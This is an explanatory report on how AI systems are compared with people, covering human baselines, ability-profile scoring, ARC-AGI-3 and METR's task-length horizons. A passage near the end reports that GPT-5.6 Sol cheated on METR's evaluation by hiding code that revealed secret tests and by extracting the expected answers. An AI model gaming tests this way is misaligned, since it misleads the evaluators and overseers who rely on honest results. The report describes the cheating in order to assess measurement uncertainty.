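Comparing AI with people from a fixed date makes it possible to track progress, but it can mislead about how a system compares with the people available today. Suppose a translator working alone makes ten errors in a long document, and a translator who checks the draft with AI makes four. A system that makes six errors does better than the translator of ten years ago, but worse than the one an agency would hire today. Morris and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars. They would rather compare them with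 drivers who have modern safety aids, since those drivers are the realistic alternative. Jaffe and Sherburn did not let their experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so their finding does not show whether Opus 5.5 would beat an expert who works with AI.

### Whether "human" means anything definite

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot define AGI. People differ in culture, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to combine their abilities into one score. Majumdar argues that even a representative sample would not solve the problem, because humans are not general problem-solvers. They are adapted to a narrow range of tasks and fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a computer.

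This is a strong objection to the bare phrase "human level", but a narrower claim can avoid it. Kang and colleagues found that six of 20 models scored higher on 960 two-option questions than online participants who read the question first and had unlimited viewing time. The claim specifies the people, tasks and conditions, and another laboratory could repeat the test and get a different answer. Under Majumdar's own approach, claims about AGI are meaningful once they specify the tasks, how often each kind occurs, the measure of success and the resources available.

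However, such a claim covers very little. Majumdar proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop meeting a definition of AGI. Likewise, the six models' scores do not establish that the models see better than people in general, or even that they would beat the same participants on different images.

### What published comparisons leave out

Many published comparisons omit details that readers need. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines used in evaluations of AI models. Romero and colleagues list problems that such reviews have found, including samples that were small or recruited for convenience, different test questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty. Wei's team called for researchers to design, run and report human baselines more rigorously and openly, and published a checklist to help them.

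Kang and colleagues separately audited 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. Only one mentioned a time limit for participants. As the team acknowledges, the original studies may have been done carefully, but readers cannot tell from the papers.

Some reporting standards now ask for this information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers who have no human baseline must explain why. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more general template, also asks how researchers made the human and AI conditions comparable. A reader can check any claim that AI "beats humans"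 with similar questions:

- Who were the people, how did the researchers find them, and did they already have the relevant skill?
- How many took part, and is the AI's lead larger than the margin of error?
- Is the human score an average, a percentile, a group's joint answer or the best individual result?
- Did people and the AI answer the same questions in the same format, and did anyone select those questions according to who could answer them?
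- How much time, pay and practice did the people get, and how many attempts and how much computing did the AI get?
- Which tools could each side use, and could the people use AI?
- When did the people take the test, and would someone doing the task today have better tools?

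## Scoring a system ability by ability

Once researchers have chosen which people to compare an AI system with, they have to decide what to test. Psychologists have spent more than a century working out which mental abilities people have and how to measure each one, and several groups of AI researchers have borrowed from that work.

### How psychologists divide up the mind

Psychologists identify abilities mainly through a statistical method called factor analysis. They give many different tests to a large group of people and look for scores that rise and fall together. For example, people with a large vocabulary usually have good general knowledge, but they may be no faster than anyone else at finding a symbol on a crowded page. When scores on several tests correlate closely, psychologists treat those tests as measures of the same underlying ability.

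The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after the three psychologists whose work it combines, arranges abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as recalling a list of words after a delay. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing. General intelligence is at the top, because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do better than average on the others. According to *A Definition of AGI*, almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals have moved towards this model since the late 1990s.

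### Ten abilities and one percentage

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the CHC model to AI in October 2025. They chose ten broad areas worth 10 points each and defined AGI as a score of 100 per cent. They split each area's points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has four points for working out the rule behind a pattern, two each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and for adapting to feedback. The team published scores for two OpenAI models.

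| Area | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
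| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and creating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 has an uneven, or "jagged", ability profile. It got full marks in two areas and none for storing new memories, which a tester might check by asking for a shopping list from an earlier conversation. It also lost all four points for accurate recall because, like GPT-4, it often made things up. Hendrycks and colleagues note that it scored best in the areas with the most training data.

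These scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. In August the website for *A Definition of AGI* still covered only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-5.

The human standard is also less definite than a percentage suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues describe 100 per cent as the level of a highly proficient person who has mastered every area, but they did not test people to set that mark. Their sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many university graduates would lose points on those. There is also no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available, which makes it harder for developers to train for the exam, but two graders may reach different totals.

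A grader also has to decide whether workarounds count. Developers often give a model long records of earlier work to reread because it lacks lasting memory, and let it search for facts because its recall is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the missing abilities. They say that rereading everything is slow and expensive, and that it fails on tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated context.

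### What an average hides

With each area expressed as a percentage, GPT-5's total is

(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) ÷ 10 = 57.

A system that scored 57 in every area, including memory storage, would get the same total. A system with full marks in nine areas and no lasting memory would get 90. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

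Average scores are more reliable for people than for AI systems because human abilities tend to be correlated, but they can still mislead. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, scored above average on an IQ test two years later but needed care for the rest of his life.

Another option is to score a system only by its weakest ability. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score 0, even though GPT-4 had zeros in four areas and GPT-5 had only one. This rule is useful for deciding whether a system has every human ability, but the score can stay the same despite great progress.

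*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues for a compromise called the generalised mean, which gives weak areas more influence than an ordinary average does. For ten scores *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ it is

M = [(*x*₁^p + *x*₂^p + … + *x*₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lowering *p* penalises weak areas more, and at extremely low values the result approaches the lowest score. The table applies three of these rules to the published profiles and to two imaginary systems.

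| System | Average (*p* = 1) | *p* = 0.5 | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 49 | 0 |
| Full marks in nine areas, 0 in one | 90 | 81 | 0 |
| 57 in every area | 57 | 57 | 57 |

With *p* at 0.5, GPT-5 scores lower than the balanced system. But an amnesiac system still scores 81, and would score 0 only if *p* were zero or less. Changing the weights also changes the results. If memory storage counted for 20 per cent of the total and the other areas shared the rest equally, GPT-5's average would fall from 57 to 51. The right *p* and weights depend on how badly a missing ability damages the work someone wants done. This varies from job to job, so the profile is more useful than any of these totals.

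### Profiles without a total

Google DeepMind's framework gives no total score. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. They add two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but recommend measuring it separately.

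Their protocol has three steps. Researchers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers, and an independent group should check them. Researchers then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults under the same conditions. Finally, they work out what percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty, and how uncertain each figure is.

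Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the human median on any faculty to struggle with at least some real-world tasks. A system that scores above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many settings. Most people would not meet this second standard. If the ten scores were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on every one. Even if every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in 11 would be.

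The paper illustrates the method with imaginary systems and does not score any real ones. Burnell and colleagues say that learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition still lack good tests, and they are working with academics to build them.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, has rated real systems, but relied more on expert judgement. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed nine scales for different abilities, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems AI has already solved, and level 5 covers everything people can do in that area. A rating is the highest level at which any AI performs reliably, so the nine ratings do not describe a single system. The table gives the OECD's ratings from November 2024, with an example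 of what level 5 would involve.

| Scale | Rating | Example of level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Learning any language from a small amount of data |
| Social interaction | 2 | Fitting into any social setting |
| Problem solving | 2 for specialised software; 1 to 3 for language models | Resolving conflicts and spotting bullying |
| Creativity | 3 | Writing an international bestseller |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 to 3 | Deciding when to delegate or abandon a long task |
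| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Doing scientific research |
| Vision | 3 | Seeing as well as a person in all conditions |
| Manipulation | 2 | Helping someone get dressed |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Assisting a disabled person at home |

Some of these ratings are badly out of date. The OECD judged that language models could read problems written in everyday language but were closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could solve. It also thought they could not produce work that advanced human thought. Since then, AI has helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026.

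The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Hardly anyone could meet it, because level 5 includes writing international bestsellers. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, and it plans to make them more consistent. The scales also include physical skills, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out. A system that could not help someone put on a coat could therefore score 100 per cent on their definition and still be far from level 5 on the OECD's scales.

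### Learning something new

These frameworks treat learning as one ability among several. François Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns, and he designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure it. The first two versions use puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as what counts as an object, so a well-read solver has little advantage.

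ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games that have no instructions and no stated goal. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's competition, expressed hope that this version would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn.

The score depends on the number of actions a player takes on first seeing a game, including those spent exploring. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the test, compares this with a median from human testers:

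score for a level = (human actions ÷ AI actions)².

If the human figure is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25 per cent. A system that completed every level but took ten times as many actions as people would score 1 per cent, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the AI failed to finish. A level can earn at most 115 per cent, so one very good result cannot make up for many poor ones.

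People have solved every game in the test, and a human player who matched the baseline throughout would score 100 per cent. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the best verified AI score at 0.51 per cent in March and 7.78 per cent in July. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's review of 160 recorded attempts, found that a common failure was to learn the immediate effect of an action but misunderstand the game as a whole.

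In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking what was happening. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100 per cent.

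Those scores depend on the software around the model, known as a harness. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Its score of 99.9 per cent came from a harness that also preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

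Whether the higher score is right depends on how workarounds should be treated. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably say that a memory aid hides a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the system with whatever is built into it, although they admit this is a little like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. The higher score seems the fairer comparison for ARC-AGI-3, since human players don't forget their reasoning after every move. The lower score is a better guide to how the model will perform in software that doesn't preserve its reasoning.

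Counting actions leaves out the thinking a system does between moves and any practice it had before the test. In Astra's case, more thinking saved money. With the standard harness, the highest reasoning setting scored 62.7 per cent for about $26,000, while the medium setting scored 38.6 per cent and cost about $48,000 because it took more actions to solve the games.

Smaller systems have improved quickly too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available Chinese model and run without internet access on limited hardware. It scored about 87 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and no single technique accounted for the results. Frieder did not train it on the test games, but some submissions used extra reinforcement learning.

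ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI as a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as a person. It says that each version measures the remaining gap between AI and people, and that the tests must advance as AI does. So a perfect score on one version does not establish AGI by this definition, and the foundation has not specified a final test that would. Critics could accuse it of raising the standard whenever AI improves, though its stated definition has not changed.

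### Having an ability and using it reliably

A profile can also hide how often a system fails at things it can normally do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the most detailed study of this, Kelly and colleagues ran each model six times on every question to estimate its chance of getting 16 answers right in a row, four for each of the four variants in a family. The five best models averaged only 86 per cent on this measure.

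Small differences in accuracy grow quickly under this rule. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on consistency. Astra, the most consistent model, was right 97.8 per cent of the time on a single try. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70 per cent of the time:

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70.

Its actual figure was 92.4 per cent, because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. The difference matters to users because asking again, or taking a majority vote among several answers, can correct occasional errors but not consistent ones.

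There is no comparable human figure for the 86 per cent. The exam's human baseline of 90.8 per cent comes from people who answered only the original question in each family, and only once. If people made mistakes at random at that rate, they would get 16 answers in a row right about 21 per cent of the time. Real people might do much better, because someone who has understood a question once will probably understand it again. Because people were not tested this way, the exam does not show that the best models are less consistent than people.

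It does provide good evidence that people and models find different things hard. People did worst on the mathematical and rule-following questions, at 76 per cent, and best on those about images, at 84 per cent. The order was reversed for models, which scored 98 per cent on the mathematical questions and 83 per cent on images. The figures for people and models come from slightly different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Models almost always solved the logical deductions that people found hardest, but had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures.

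Extra reasoning did not help much with images either. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematical questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on image questions. This suggests that the model's difficulty with images lies mostly in perceiving them correctly rather than in reasoning about them.

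### Whether human tests work on machines

These differences are the basis of the main objection to ability testing. In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a GPT-3-era chapter for the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that human tests exist to tell people apart, so their designers leave out whatever every test taker can be expected to know. In his example, a program might correctly explain what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but be unable to say whether a watermelon can be folded, which exams for teenagers don't test because every teenager knows the answer.

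The objection applies especially to the CHC model, because its broad abilities come from correlations among people, which may not hold in a machine. Kelly and colleagues found that, among the 12 best models, a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted its failure on other variants in the same family. This is not strong evidence on its own, because these models made few mistakes and people's careless slips may be just as scattered. But it means that a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability altogether.

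Davis also warned that a change too small for a person to notice could make an AI fail. Many of the chapter's examples no longer apply to the best models, but the problem remains. In one family of spatial questions from *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, against 11 for the other three variants combined. In about 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a riddle and missed the altered detail, or accepted a false premise.

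Davis also worried that human tests seldom reward saying "I don't know", a skill that matters a great deal at work. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39 per cent of the questions they got wrong, compared with 14 per cent for Google's models and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. They did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so we cannot tell from these figures which company's models are best at recognising their own mistakes.

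The best reply is to treat these concerns as requirements for a better test. Burnell and colleagues are interested in what a system can do, whatever process it uses. On this view, a reasoning test only has to predict how well a machine will do on other reasoning tasks, which researchers can check. It doesn't have to show that the machine reasons as people do. Researchers can use private questions, vary the format, include tasks that people find trivial and test metacognition directly. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend rewording questions and trying closely related ones. Doing well under all these conditions is much stronger evidence that a system has the ability than doing well on a single exam. Burnell and colleagues add that a company should still test the system on the actual work before using it.

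This answers most of Davis's objection, but it works only for weaknesses that somebody thinks to test, and it is less effective against rare errors. Davis worried that an absurd mistake could be too rare to show up in controlled testing but still cause a disaster in use. By a standard rule of thumb, a system that makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as 3 ÷ *n*. A perfect score on 544 questions is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about one in 180. At that rate, a company handling 10,000 similar requests a day would face around 55 mistakes daily, possibly including some that no human employee would make.

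## Measuring the length of task a system can finish

A system can have every ability a job needs and still fail to finish it, just as a capable person can lose track of a project halfway through. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, therefore measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It defines length as the time a human professional needs for the task, so a task that takes a professional an hour counts as an hour long, even though an AI that completes it is usually several times faster.

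### Timing people and fitting a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks that a computer could mark, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four file names is a shell script (a list of commands for a computer), takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Getting a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

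The team then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

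Next they ran each AI model about eight times on every task. Success rates fell as human time rose, and the team described the fall for each model with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve often used for probabilities:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t))).

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *β* is how steeply success falls each time *t* doubles. The values of *h* and *β* are those that best fit the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time.

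The same curve gives the length for any other success rate. Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.7. At 80 per cent success the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so

log₂(4 hours ÷ t) = 1.39 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2,

t ≈ 4 hours ÷ 2² = 1 hour.

The table shows the model's predicted success at other lengths.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
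| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

An employer who needed 99 per cent reliability would have to limit this model to tasks of about two and a half minutes, assuming the curve holds at that level. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

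Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also notes how large this gap is. If a model had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its success rate would halve with each fixed increase in task length, and its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. The gap in real models is wider, which suggests that success depends on more than length. For example, some tasks may be much harder for AI than others of the same length.

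### What a four-hour horizon leaves out

A model's time horizon is an average over tasks that vary a great deal, so a four-hour horizon does not mean the model has an even chance on every four-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only ones where running it again would help.

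The human times also come from people who were new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. By that ratio, a task that takes a contractor four hours might take a maintainer 13 to 48 minutes. AI performance fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. METR suggests thinking of its tasks as work for a new hire or a freelancer.

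The figure also does not carry over to other kinds of work. METR found that horizons in other fields were growing exponentially too, but were at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In March 2025, the best models could do some software tasks that took people hours, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that they could not reliably handle fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace.

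Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would still be one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR wants its long tasks to resemble debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem and the worker has to remember what has already failed.

### From two seconds to a working week

In the 2025 paper, horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days.

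In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the task set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the new set, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old one. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. METR thinks the added tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration came from changing the test.

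METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, adds tasks that would probably take people far longer than those in the original set. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

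The table shows how the estimates have changed. The first four come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
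| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | – |

Progress has been faster than some close observers expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Opus 4.6 got halfway to the central forecast within weeks, and Astra's horizon of a working week is close to the top of Cotra's range. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the January revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets, but the November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

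Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025 that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Reaching that from 40 hours takes about two more doublings, or seven to eight months at the current pace. A model could therefore get there in 2027 if growth continues and the 40-hour figure is roughly right.

### Measuring very long tasks

Timing people on week-long tasks is slow and expensive. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of professional time, so 31 such tasks would take almost 5,000 hours, nearly twice the total for the original study. In the January set, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the others.

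The best models also failed too few of the tasks. To locate the point where success drops to half, researchers need plenty of tasks on both sides of it. Most of the tasks behind the original figures took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). As a result, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was more than 12 times the lower end. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours on that set was unreliable.

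Small statistical choices have large effects because there is so little data at the top of the range. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a technique that discourages extreme estimates. Correcting it in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but made less difference to older ones. The table's January figures predate the correction.

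The human times are uncertain too. METR thinks they are probably too long, because its contractors lack the background professionals have in their ordinary work. But leaving out failed attempts can make them too short, because people who would have needed much longer may have given up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that allowing for those failures raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the times were consistently wrong by as much as people typically differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

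The doubling time is much less sensitive and changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. At the current pace, an error of a factor of 2.3 would move the date at which AI can finish tasks that take a working month by only about four months. The slope could still be wrong if the error grew with task length. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, their quick times would make those tasks look too short and understate recent growth. ErnestScribbler could not check this and asked METR for the data.

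### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. In the original study they generally were. The logarithm of the time people took accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in average success rate between tasks. But those success rates were averaged over many models, and tasks of the same length still varied widely in difficulty for AI.

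METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time increases difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They let the shape of the relationship between time and difficulty vary to fit the data, while requiring that longer tasks never become easier on average. Their curves predicted results on tasks they had set aside better than METR's did.

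Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started near the beginning of this flat stretch, so its successors could gain several doublings in horizon from modest improvements. This means that equal jumps on the chart need not be equal improvements in ability, though Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

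The method assumes that success rates fall as tasks get longer, which can be false outside software. The Center for AI Safety tried the method on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, using the professionals' working times to group the projects by length. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer, so the method did not work.

For example, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 per cent of the projects. If its chance of success were 15.8 per cent at every length, the curve would never cross 50 per cent and the model would have no horizon. If its chance of success rose with length, any crossing point would mean the opposite of what it usually does, because the model would do better on tasks longer than that point.

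The projects mix very different kinds of work. Current models cannot transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do fairly quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Within programming, a longer task usually has more steps that can go wrong. When the work ranges from music to architecture, the kind of work can matter more than its length. A relationship between a project's length and success could still appear as models improve, since even the best model succeeded on fewer than one project in six, leaving few successes to compare. For now, time horizons are a good way to compare systems on software tasks, but there is no single horizon for paid work in general.

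### When passing the test is not enough

Even in software, a program can pass every automatic check and still be unacceptable. The SWE-bench benchmark uses real problems from public software projects, and a system passes if its code change satisfies the project's tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected about half of the AI changes that passed, either for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, emptysqua.re's review of the original paper, attributes the finding to a follow-up by METR.

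Maintainers reject human work too, so the figure of half doesn't measure AI's shortcomings alone. But it shows how much a pass rate can overstate usable work. If a model passed the automatic checks on 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and maintainers accepted half of those, it would deliver acceptable work only 25 per cent of the time. Its horizon for acceptable work would be shorter than four hours. AI performance also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scores.

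Real work also tends to be messier than a test. The goal may be unclear, circumstances may change, or the worker may have to look for missing information. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 such features and found that, among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But models were improving at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks, so messiness may delay AI's ability to do real work rather than prevent it.

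A model can also pass without doing the task. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same basic software. In one case, Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted the source code that set out the expected answer. Sol's horizon depended heavily on which cheating attempts METR caught and how it scored them. METR looks for cheating with automatic searches and human reviewers, but cheating becomes a larger source of uncertainty as models get better at finding loopholes.

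### Tasks that need judgement

A computer could mark all of METR's original tasks, so horizons might have grown fastest on the tasks that developers can most easily train for with reinforcement learning. METR's November update includes tasks that need judgement, chosen for their relevance to AI research.

In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A good design has to measure something worth knowing, and no program can check that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff found none of the AI designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true only if the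 bar is lower than the standard for a design METR would use. This is still a large improvement in a single year, so the task is better evidence that models lag in judgement than that they have stopped improving at it.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had probably used the same material in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 on a collection of conceptual arguments that people had already rated (METR, 2026). Scoring arguments is easier to measure than designing evaluations, because researchers can compare a model's ratings directly with human ones. But there may be no fact about how good an argument is, so a low score could partly reflect reasonable disagreement. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

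Evidence from AI companies' own work also suggests a gap. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original tasks, which were less difficult and easier to verify. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the companies' internal figures with METR-style horizons estimated from the models' scores on other benchmarks. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest.

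The size of that gap is uncertain. The longer horizons are estimates rather than METR measurements, and if the companies measured task length by how long it took employees who already knew the project, much of the difference could come from whose time was measured. METR's contractors were up to 18 times slower than the maintainers on the same work. But this difference in speed would not explain why the internal horizon grew more slowly, because a constant difference between the two groups would leave the growth rate unchanged.

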